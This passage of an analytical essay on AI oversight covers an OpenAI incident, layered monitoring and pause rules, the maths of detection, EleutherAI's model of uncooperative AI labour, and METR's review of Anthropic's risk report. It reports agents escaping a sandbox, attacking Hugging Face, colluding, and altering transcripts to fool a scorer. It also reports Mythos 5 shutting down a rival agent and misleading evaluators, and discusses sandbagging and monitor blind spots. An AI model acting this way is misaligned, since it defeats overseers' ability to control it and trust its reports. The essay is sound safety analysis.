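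Staff and AI agents at Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped the activity there. They were already reconstructing events with open-source models when OpenAI got in touch. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to their own company's network. On 19 July, after that day's alarm, they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

The incident is good evidence that a company can receive several warnings and fail to act on them, but weaker evidence about scheming. The agents knew they were breaking rules, but they were trying to pass a test and made little effort to deceive people. A scheming model would have more reason to avoid the obvious misbehavior that gave these agents away, such as overloading a shared service until it failed.

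It also shows how quickly copies of a model can start working together. Nobody had instructed these agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had meant to prevent it. If the company had relied on some of the agents to watch the others, many of the watchers might have joined the attack.

### Having an AI read the evidence

The investigation itself depended on AI monitors. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in credits. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that OpenAI had to raise the token limit from 40 million to 400 million a minute.

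GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the incident. The investigators had no access to the other model, which was responsible for most of the incident. They describe their AI agents as often unreliable, and at least one search missed an instance of tampering they already knew about. An older model might have had less reason to favour the agents under investigation, but it would have had more trouble following the transcripts, because some of the activity in them was very complex.

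The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that they misrepresented what the agents had done. All the alterations they saw were small and apparently intended to fool the automated scorer, but they couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. OpenAI's technical report, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

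This weakens the premise that a monitor sees enough. A company may count a session as covered because a monitor read the transcript, even though the transcript omits the part that matters. In this case, though, the agents' reasoning usually revealed what they were doing.

### Pauses and faster alarms

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. By then, OpenAI was also worried that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out critically dangerous cyberattacks.

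Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also became compulsory for all other use with tools. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before these changes.

By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with four layers before an alarm reaches a person:

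- Probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and actions.
- An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with other records, such as network logs.

The layers deal with false alarms much as the second check did in the example above. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms, since the later layers can discard them. Those layers use more resources per case, but far fewer cases reach them.

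NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the reviewing model also reads a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag. This lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. For example, if the reviewer found three harmful sessions in the sample, the probes had probably missed about 60. The estimate would leave out anything the reviewer also failed to recognise. The probes don't screen advanced training runs or internal coding, so the reviewer reads that work directly.

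OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. OpenAI had also had three months to learn what this incident looked like. Above all, a replay can show when an alarm would have sounded but not how people would have responded, and on 27 June people let the test continue.

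The company's new rule for severe alarms is therefore at least as important as the monitors. Safety, security and research staff are alerted at any hour and are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the agents kept working because nobody saw a need to stop them. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption and the possible harm is great.

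In a real incident in September, a model in training found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

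This is a far better response than the one in June, and better than OpenBrain's in the race ending. But network records can confirm an unauthorised connection to the internet. OpenBrain's staff have only a statistical oddity and some unreliable probes, and no half-hour investigation could show that their alarm was false. A rule like OpenAI's would require them to pause Agent-4 and keep it paused, perhaps for months. So far, OpenAI has shown that it will accept delays of about two weeks, after incidents that nobody disputed.

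The fast response also covers only OpenAI's most advanced training. For its other work, alerts reach people during office hours at most, according to Diario TI's comparison of the three companies. A model that misbehaved on a Friday night could have the whole weekend before anyone looked. Agent-3 in AI 2027 thinks at thirty times human speed, so a weekend would give it time for about two months of human thinking.

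OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases by itself, and it is already working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alarm. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay and the temptation to explain an alarm away. But every false alarm would interrupt someone's work, which would put the company under pressure to make the monitors less sensitive.

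## When monitoring would stop catching misbehaviour

Faster alarms help only while monitors can still detect misbehaviour. A model's first attempts at scheming will probably be clumsy, and a weaker model could detect many of them. A later model may scheme so well that its predecessor detects nothing. Predecessor monitoring can do the most good between these two stages, because a company that catches clumsy scheming can change course before it builds a model that hides its scheming well.

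*AI 2027* leaves out the period when models scheme but do it badly enough to be caught. Agent-3 doesn't scheme, and Agent-4 schemes well enough that the authors doubt a real company would catch it. OpenBrain would have been safer if an earlier, weaker model had schemed first and given itself away. Whether a real company gets that warning depends on how early models start scheming, how often they try it and how quickly they get better at it.

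### How chances of detection add up

An unreliable monitor can still catch a model that schemes repeatedly. If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, its chance of catching at least one of twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With only two attempts, the chance is 19%.

The chance of catching misbehaviour also depends on how good models are at scheming when they start. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation makes ten attempts, and that the monitor's chance of catching each attempt starts at 10% and halves with every generation. The company then has a 65% chance of catching at least one attempt by the first generation, and an 87% chance across all generations. If scheming starts two generations later, when the monitor catches only 2.5% of attempts, the overall chance drops to about 40%. Models that start scheming later are more dangerous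 partly because they skip the stage at which they would have been easy to catch. A company can also shorten that stage by accident if it trains away the clumsy attempts without changing the model's goals.

These calculations assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, but a monitor may miss many attempts for the same reason. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a monitor can recognise the kind of sabotage a model uses, and that it catches half the attempts if it can. Its average catch rate is still 10%, but its chance of catching at least one of twenty attempts is about 20%, and barely higher for a hundred attempts. A predecessor that shares its successor's blind spots has roughly this problem.

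Most of the misbehaviour that companies have caught so far has been crude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face described what they were doing in their reasoning and made little effort to deceive anyone. This is what we would expect to see at the start of the stretch, but also if some models were already scheming too well to get caught. The lack of skilled schemers in the record is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

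### What AI control promises

Research on AI control is largely about making good use of this period. Researchers assume the worst about a model's intentions, so a company may be able to show that it can safely use a model of limited ability even if it cannot tell whether the model is aligned.

If a model does try to misbehave, control may also give the company clear evidence of it, which would persuade sceptical leaders far more easily than OpenBrain's noise test and probes. Control also gives the company time to use the model's work, including work on making later models safer.

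None of this guarantees that monitoring will work on much stronger systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a 2026 post, states that "once systems are sufficiently capable, control becomes infeasible". The post predicts that companies will find it increasingly hard to compete without leaving decisions to AIs, so it treats control as a way to safely reach a later stage in which trusted AIs would do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors.

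A footnote sets aside one exception, in which a company might control powerful AIs by using somewhat weaker ones that it trusts. This is predecessor monitoring, and the footnote points out that the company would not be controlling the weaker AIs. The company can therefore extend control to stronger models only if it has some other reason to trust the weaker ones.

A Redwood Research post advises handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than automating safety research requires, and probably no smarter than the best human experts. Such AIs are less likely to scheme, easier to check and less able to take over if something goes wrong. They would still be very productive, since they might run more than thirty times as fast as people. The post therefore recommends stopping near the limit of control and making the AIs at that level trustworthy, much as the Plan C roadmap does.

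### Whether the slowdown ending is too hopeful

People who agree that control has a limit disagree about what would happen near it. Max Harms, who wrote the MIRI review of *AI 2027*, thinks the slowdown ending is too hopeful about almost everything after the committee's vote. He expects political leaders to treat misalignment as a management problem and call for better oversight, when they need an AI with a fundamentally different kind of mind. If either the United States or China went back to an older model, he expects the other country to overtake it. If both paused, he thinks some developers would move their models to other countries. He believes only a global moratorium would be likely to work.

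Harms also has a technical objection to how OpenBrain chooses its training methods. OpenBrain avoids training Safer-1's thoughts to look nice, which he considers a good step, but its researchers still try different methods and keep those whose results seem safe. If they select hard enough for models that seem safe, they may end up with one that only seems safe, which the monitor would have helped to produce but could not catch.

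This problem grows with the amount of selection the researchers do. Choosing the best of sixteen training methods uses at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, so it is unlikely to make a model good at fooling a particular monitor. Training a model directly on its monitor's verdicts is riskier because it may involve millions of small adjustments. OpenBrain could therefore learn a good deal from Safer-1's reasoning at fairly low risk if it stopped after a few rounds of selection instead of continuing until no warnings remained.

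Events since Harms wrote in 2025 also give some reason to hope that companies will respond to alarms. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models for eleven days this autumn after one model reached the internet. But pausing for eleven days is much easier than going back to a weaker model for months. Harms acknowledges that the slowdown ending was not meant to be realistic, so his criticism applies mainly to treating it as a plan.

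### Small steps between generations

A more hopeful argument is that each generation of AI only needs to align and monitor a slightly more capable successor, so no AI ever has to oversee one much smarter than itself. As AIs do more work, that work becomes harder for people to evaluate, but AIs also put more labour into evaluating it. People would then have to verify only one system themselves, at about human level, while they can still check its work.

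A Redwood Research post describes a similar hope as a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs that people rely on would only need to be aligned and wise enough to build successors that are better aligned and wiser, so that errors shrink over the generations. Redwood tentatively estimates that such AIs, given a good start, would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside dangers. That estimate assumes that the AIs are not scheming, but a company would need its monitors to find out whether they are. Redwood is also unsure how easy it would be to get into such a basin, or whether one exists.

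Critics of the small-steps argument doubt that errors would shrink. Even small risks add up over many handovers, and Engels and colleagues' Elo results suggest that small steps help only where the monitor starts with an advantage.

A deeper disagreement is about what alignment consists of. If it has a simple core, such as a stable wish to follow certain people's instructions, an AI with this core might be able to pass it on. If it is a large collection of lessons about particular situations, each new level of ability may require lessons that no earlier AI has learned. Training a model not to make up facts does not make it much better at noticing flattery, and a model that can spot a misleading test report may not recognise sabotage of a new kind of research.

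Computer security gives the critics some support. Engineers keep fixing flaws, but the number of flaws does not fall steadily towards zero, because new features add more. Oversight could likewise fail to eliminate faults in AI models if each generation fixed the faults it understood while its successor acquired new ones.

The best reply is that a trusted AI can not only repair known faults but also warn people that it no longer understands its successor, ask them for help, and advise them to slow down. A chain of AIs that stops at the limit of its competence is much safer than one that continues. This requires each AI to recognise that limit, and a company racing its competitors to stop when the AI tells it to.

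The argument also depends on the first model being trustworthy. A model that is too weak to do much harm isn't necessarily aligned, and a company that confuses the two may start the chain with a misaligned one. The company would then rely on that model's judgment to monitor a stronger successor, when the first model's weakness no longer offered protection.

### Reassuring evidence that is wrong

Predecessors could also certify an unsafe successor without any of them scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if a company uses each generation of AIs to estimate the chance that the next one is scheming, the estimate could be badly wrong even if every AI involved is trying to help.

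Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to seize control and see whether it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how well the results predict the AI's behaviour when more is at stake. People's judgment on such questions is unreliable, and AIs trained on their approval may learn to produce work that looks right to them.

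Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. Its current AIs produce ten studies, each of which would halve the odds of scheming if it were independent of the others. Ten independent studies would reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, which has a one-in-four chance of being false, and if it is false, the studies would look just as reassuring even if the model were scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 6%. A company that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the chance by a factor of more than two hundred, even if no individual study contained any other mistake.

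*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives several reasons why mistakes would be harder to spot in research by AIs than in research by people. Copies of one model share weights and habits, so their studies are less independent than studies by different people. AIs can also produce far more research than anyone can read. They may make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Eventually the argument for a model's safety might depend on ideas that people cannot follow.

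Monitoring could stop protecting a company before any model had learned to deceive its predecessor, if the predecessor's reassuring report were mistaken in a way that people could not detect. In most sciences, researchers would find such an error later, when an experiment failed or a device broke. With a sufficiently capable AI, the failure that exposed the error could be catastrophic.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that fix one known fault at a time, such as flattery or deception. The agents reliably improved models' scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general ability. The researchers had chosen the benchmarks in advance, so nobody had to rely on an AI's opinion of whether a fix had worked.

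This is good evidence that AIs can help with faults people already know how to measure. It provides little evidence that they can help with scheming, since a skilled schemer would do well on a benchmark for scheming. The paper likewise distinguishes its own experiments from research that is hard to supervise. It also raises the problem of an agent that secretly uses benchmark data and whose method still passes automated review.

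A company could nevertheless use such agents to remove the more ordinary faults from its monitors. Agent-3's carelessness and sycophancy are closer to these known failures than Agent-4's scheming is. A more diligent Agent-3 would still lack a reliable way to judge Agent-4's best research, but it might report that it couldn't judge it.

### The race between monitoring and evasion

The AI research group EleutherAI has put some of these arguments into equations. Its dynamical model, written mainly by David Johnston with substantial help from AI, tracks the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI. It divides this labour into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a mature later audit would flag it and it tends to make future AIs uncooperative. The definition covers more than scheming, and a single AI can do both kinds of work.

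The main quantities, with simplified symbols, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of AI labour that is uncooperative | 5% at the start |
| k | Leakage, the rate at which cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 6.2% |
| r | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, relative to cooperative work | 1 |
| m | Accumulated means of detecting and fixing misbehaviour | Equal to e at the start |
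| e | Accumulated ways for misbehaviour to escape notice | Equal to m at the start |
| a | How much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour adds, relative to the monitoring that a unit of cooperative labour adds | 2 |

People and cooperative AIs add to m by building monitors and correcting faults. Uncooperative AIs add to e by finding ways to avoid notice. But e also grows without any such effort, because larger and more complicated AI systems are harder to watch. The share of misbehaviour that monitors can observe is:

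O = m / (m + e)

This is 50% at the start. Developers have fixed only part of what they can observe, so the fixed share, f, starts at about 28%. Once AIs do nearly all the work, the amount of new uncooperative work is:

(1 − f) × [k(1 − q) + r·q]

The first term in the square brackets is the uncooperative work that comes from cooperative work, and the second is the uncooperative work that comes from earlier uncooperative work. Fixes catch a share f of both. The uncooperative share, q, grows if what remains is more than a fraction q of all new work, and shrinks if it is less.

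With the central estimates, q settles at about 25%. Leakage then contributes about 0.05 and reproduction 0.25. Fixes now stop only 19% of the total, because uncooperative AIs have added to e and there are fewer cooperative ones to add to m, so about 0.24 gets through. Some fixes discard work, which leaves total output at about 0.96. Since 0.24 is 25% of that, the uncooperative share stays the same.

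This balance is fragile because uncooperative work weakens monitoring, which lets more uncooperative work through. If r rises by only 3–4%, the uncooperative share in the central case grows until there is a takeover. EleutherAI finds that higher leakage and better reproduction matter more than being better at evading monitors. A company may therefore gain more from producing fewer misaligned models than from improving its monitor.

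EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. Any one of four changes would bring the central case below 10%: cutting leakage by about half, making uncooperative work reproduce 30% less well, monitoring about three times as much, or fixing known problems roughly six times as fast. Faster fixing alone cannot bring the share below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems their monitors have not detected.

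The estimates behind these results are uncertain, so EleutherAI also ran the equations with many different values. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. Observed misbehaviour gave some indication of which runs these would be. Parity, when AI labour contributes as much to AI development as human labour does, is a useful time to check. If monitors were then seeing no more misbehaviour than today, 60% of the runs ended well, against 29% if they were seeing more. But low observed misbehaviour never proved that a run was safe, because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

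AI labour may be close to parity with human labour at Anthropic. EleutherAI began with AI labour worth about a fifth of human labour and expected parity after about a year. On the same scale, METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research would make AI labour there worth roughly four fifths of human labour. The comparison is rough because METR's baseline period already included some help from AI, but it still suggests that this check may be due sooner than EleutherAI expected.

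### What the equations say about Agent-4

EleutherAI also interprets the arrival of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* as a sudden jump in leakage to 90%, meaning that nearly all attempts to build cooperative AI produce uncooperative AI instead. Such a jump should be visible because uncooperative AIs need time to develop new ways of avoiding notice. Until they do, even monitors that detect only a tenth of misbehaviour will report much more of it than before.

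A gradual change could be much harder to see. In one illustration, about 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative, but monitors observe so little of it that they report only 2.5%, the rate seen today. EleutherAI doesn't think monitoring is that poor, but the example shows why a steady rate of alarms can be misleading when nobody knows what share of misbehaviour the monitors see.

Agent-4 leaves a visible trace in the story. But it may need less time to learn evasion than the equations allow, because Agent-3 has already graded it during training. A model trained this way could already be skilled at hiding from its predecessor when it starts work.

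For the slowdown ending, EleutherAI calculates that with leakage at 90%, OpenBrain would need to become 30 times as productive at monitoring and fix problems 30 times as fast to keep the uncooperative share just above 10%. EleutherAI interprets the slowdown as making AI progress ten times slower and safety investment ten times larger. Slower progress gives monitoring ten times as long to keep up with each advance. If results grow with the square root of investment, the extra money multiplies them by about three, for a combined improvement of about 30 times.

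This match deserves little confidence. Many of the inputs come from EleutherAI's interpretation of a few sentences in the story, and leakage of 80% or 99% would give very different answers. The calculation is more useful as a warning that a company may need a very large increase in monitoring once most of what it builds is misaligned.

A larger weakness is that the equations treat all of today's misbehaviour as helping to make later models misbehave, when most of it does not. EleutherAI simplified this way because it expects misbehaviour to become more self-propagating. If only a tenth of misbehaviour has this effect, uncooperative work ends up at around 1.5% of the total instead of 25%. On the other hand, the equations leave out sudden opportunities for uncooperative AIs to spread. In runs where such opportunities came and went, the share of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and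 29%.

### Preserving cooperation and creating it

Both the equations and monitoring itself are most reliable when cooperative work greatly outweighs uncooperative work. If one in fifty pieces of safety research is sabotaged, the other forty-nine will probably still reveal what the saboteurs wanted to hide, but if half are sabotaged, people may no longer know which results to believe. Monitoring might therefore keep AI work mostly cooperative if it already is, but be unable to make it so or even to show a company whether it is.

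On this view, a company first needs some independent reason to believe that its AIs are mostly cooperative. It can then use monitors to notice when that starts to change, and respond while most of its AIs are still helping. The goal is to monitor and respond fast enough that a dangerous change cannot happen between checks.

In AI 2027's race ending, Agent-4 is already doing most of the important research when OpenBrain finds evidence against it. Cooperation has already gone by then, so OpenBrain needs monitoring to restore it rather than preserve it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain removes Agent-4 and starts again with a model whose reasoning people can read, which gives monitoring a better state to preserve.

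In EleutherAI's central case, reducing the initial share of uncooperative work makes no difference in the long run, because leakage brings the share back up to the same 25%. A company has to keep improving its monitoring for as long as it keeps building more capable AIs.

Patient schemers are the hardest case for this approach. A model might behave well for months while waiting for one chance to do something decisive, and the observed rate of misbehaviour would not change. The best reply is that cooperative AIs would have far more labour to search for weaknesses, so they would probably find and close the opportunity first. That is plausible if the schemers must spread gradually from one generation to the next, but less reassuring if one successful backdoor would be enough, since the monitor might get only one or two chances to catch it.

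EleutherAI suggests that companies could also use older, better-tested AIs to build new AI, in place of frontier models whose behaviour they understand less well. The older model would then do the sensitive work itself, so nobody would have to rely on it to catch a more capable model doing that work badly. This would slow progress, so a company in a race would be unlikely to do it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

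Outside reviewers have now examined Anthropic's argument, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), that its models are safe enough to use. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". In one controlled test, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. It also sometimes misled evaluators about the quality of its work.

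Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without getting caught. Its other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so for hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, the case most like Agent-4.

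In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

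The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Their limited access makes the review weak evidence about how well the monitoring works, though it is better evidence about Anthropic's argument for low risk, since they could see what that argument depended on.

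A safety argument that rests on models' limited capability gets weaker with every generation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned, and a misaligned model would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe without anyone stopping it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If its successor is no more likely to be misaligned but would have a 20% chance of causing one, the risk is 2%, twenty times as high. The risk rises even though the company's alignment work has not become worse, because the company has lost the protection that its models' limits provided.

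If the older model went months without a serious incident, people might take this as proof that the safeguards work, when the model had been too weak to test them. A company that carried this confidence over to the next model would repeat the mistake of OpenBrain's less worried researchers, who cite the monitoring of Agent-4 as a reason not to worry.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report's limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Its models may also have more information about how it monitors them than it believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's warning that this would reduce confidence that models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. A model might also perform badly on purpose to be monitored less, which would lead the company to underestimate the capabilities on which its argument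 depends.

There are signs that the next generation may be close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

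For those models, Anthropic and other companies will need stronger evidence that their safeguards work. Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews to have different terms, after Anthropic announced that it would give evaluators more access. Reviewers could then compare what the monitors report with what the models actually did. They would have to repeat this for each new model, because a monitor's success with Mythos 5 is weak evidence that it would succeed with a model that is better at hiding its misbehaviour.
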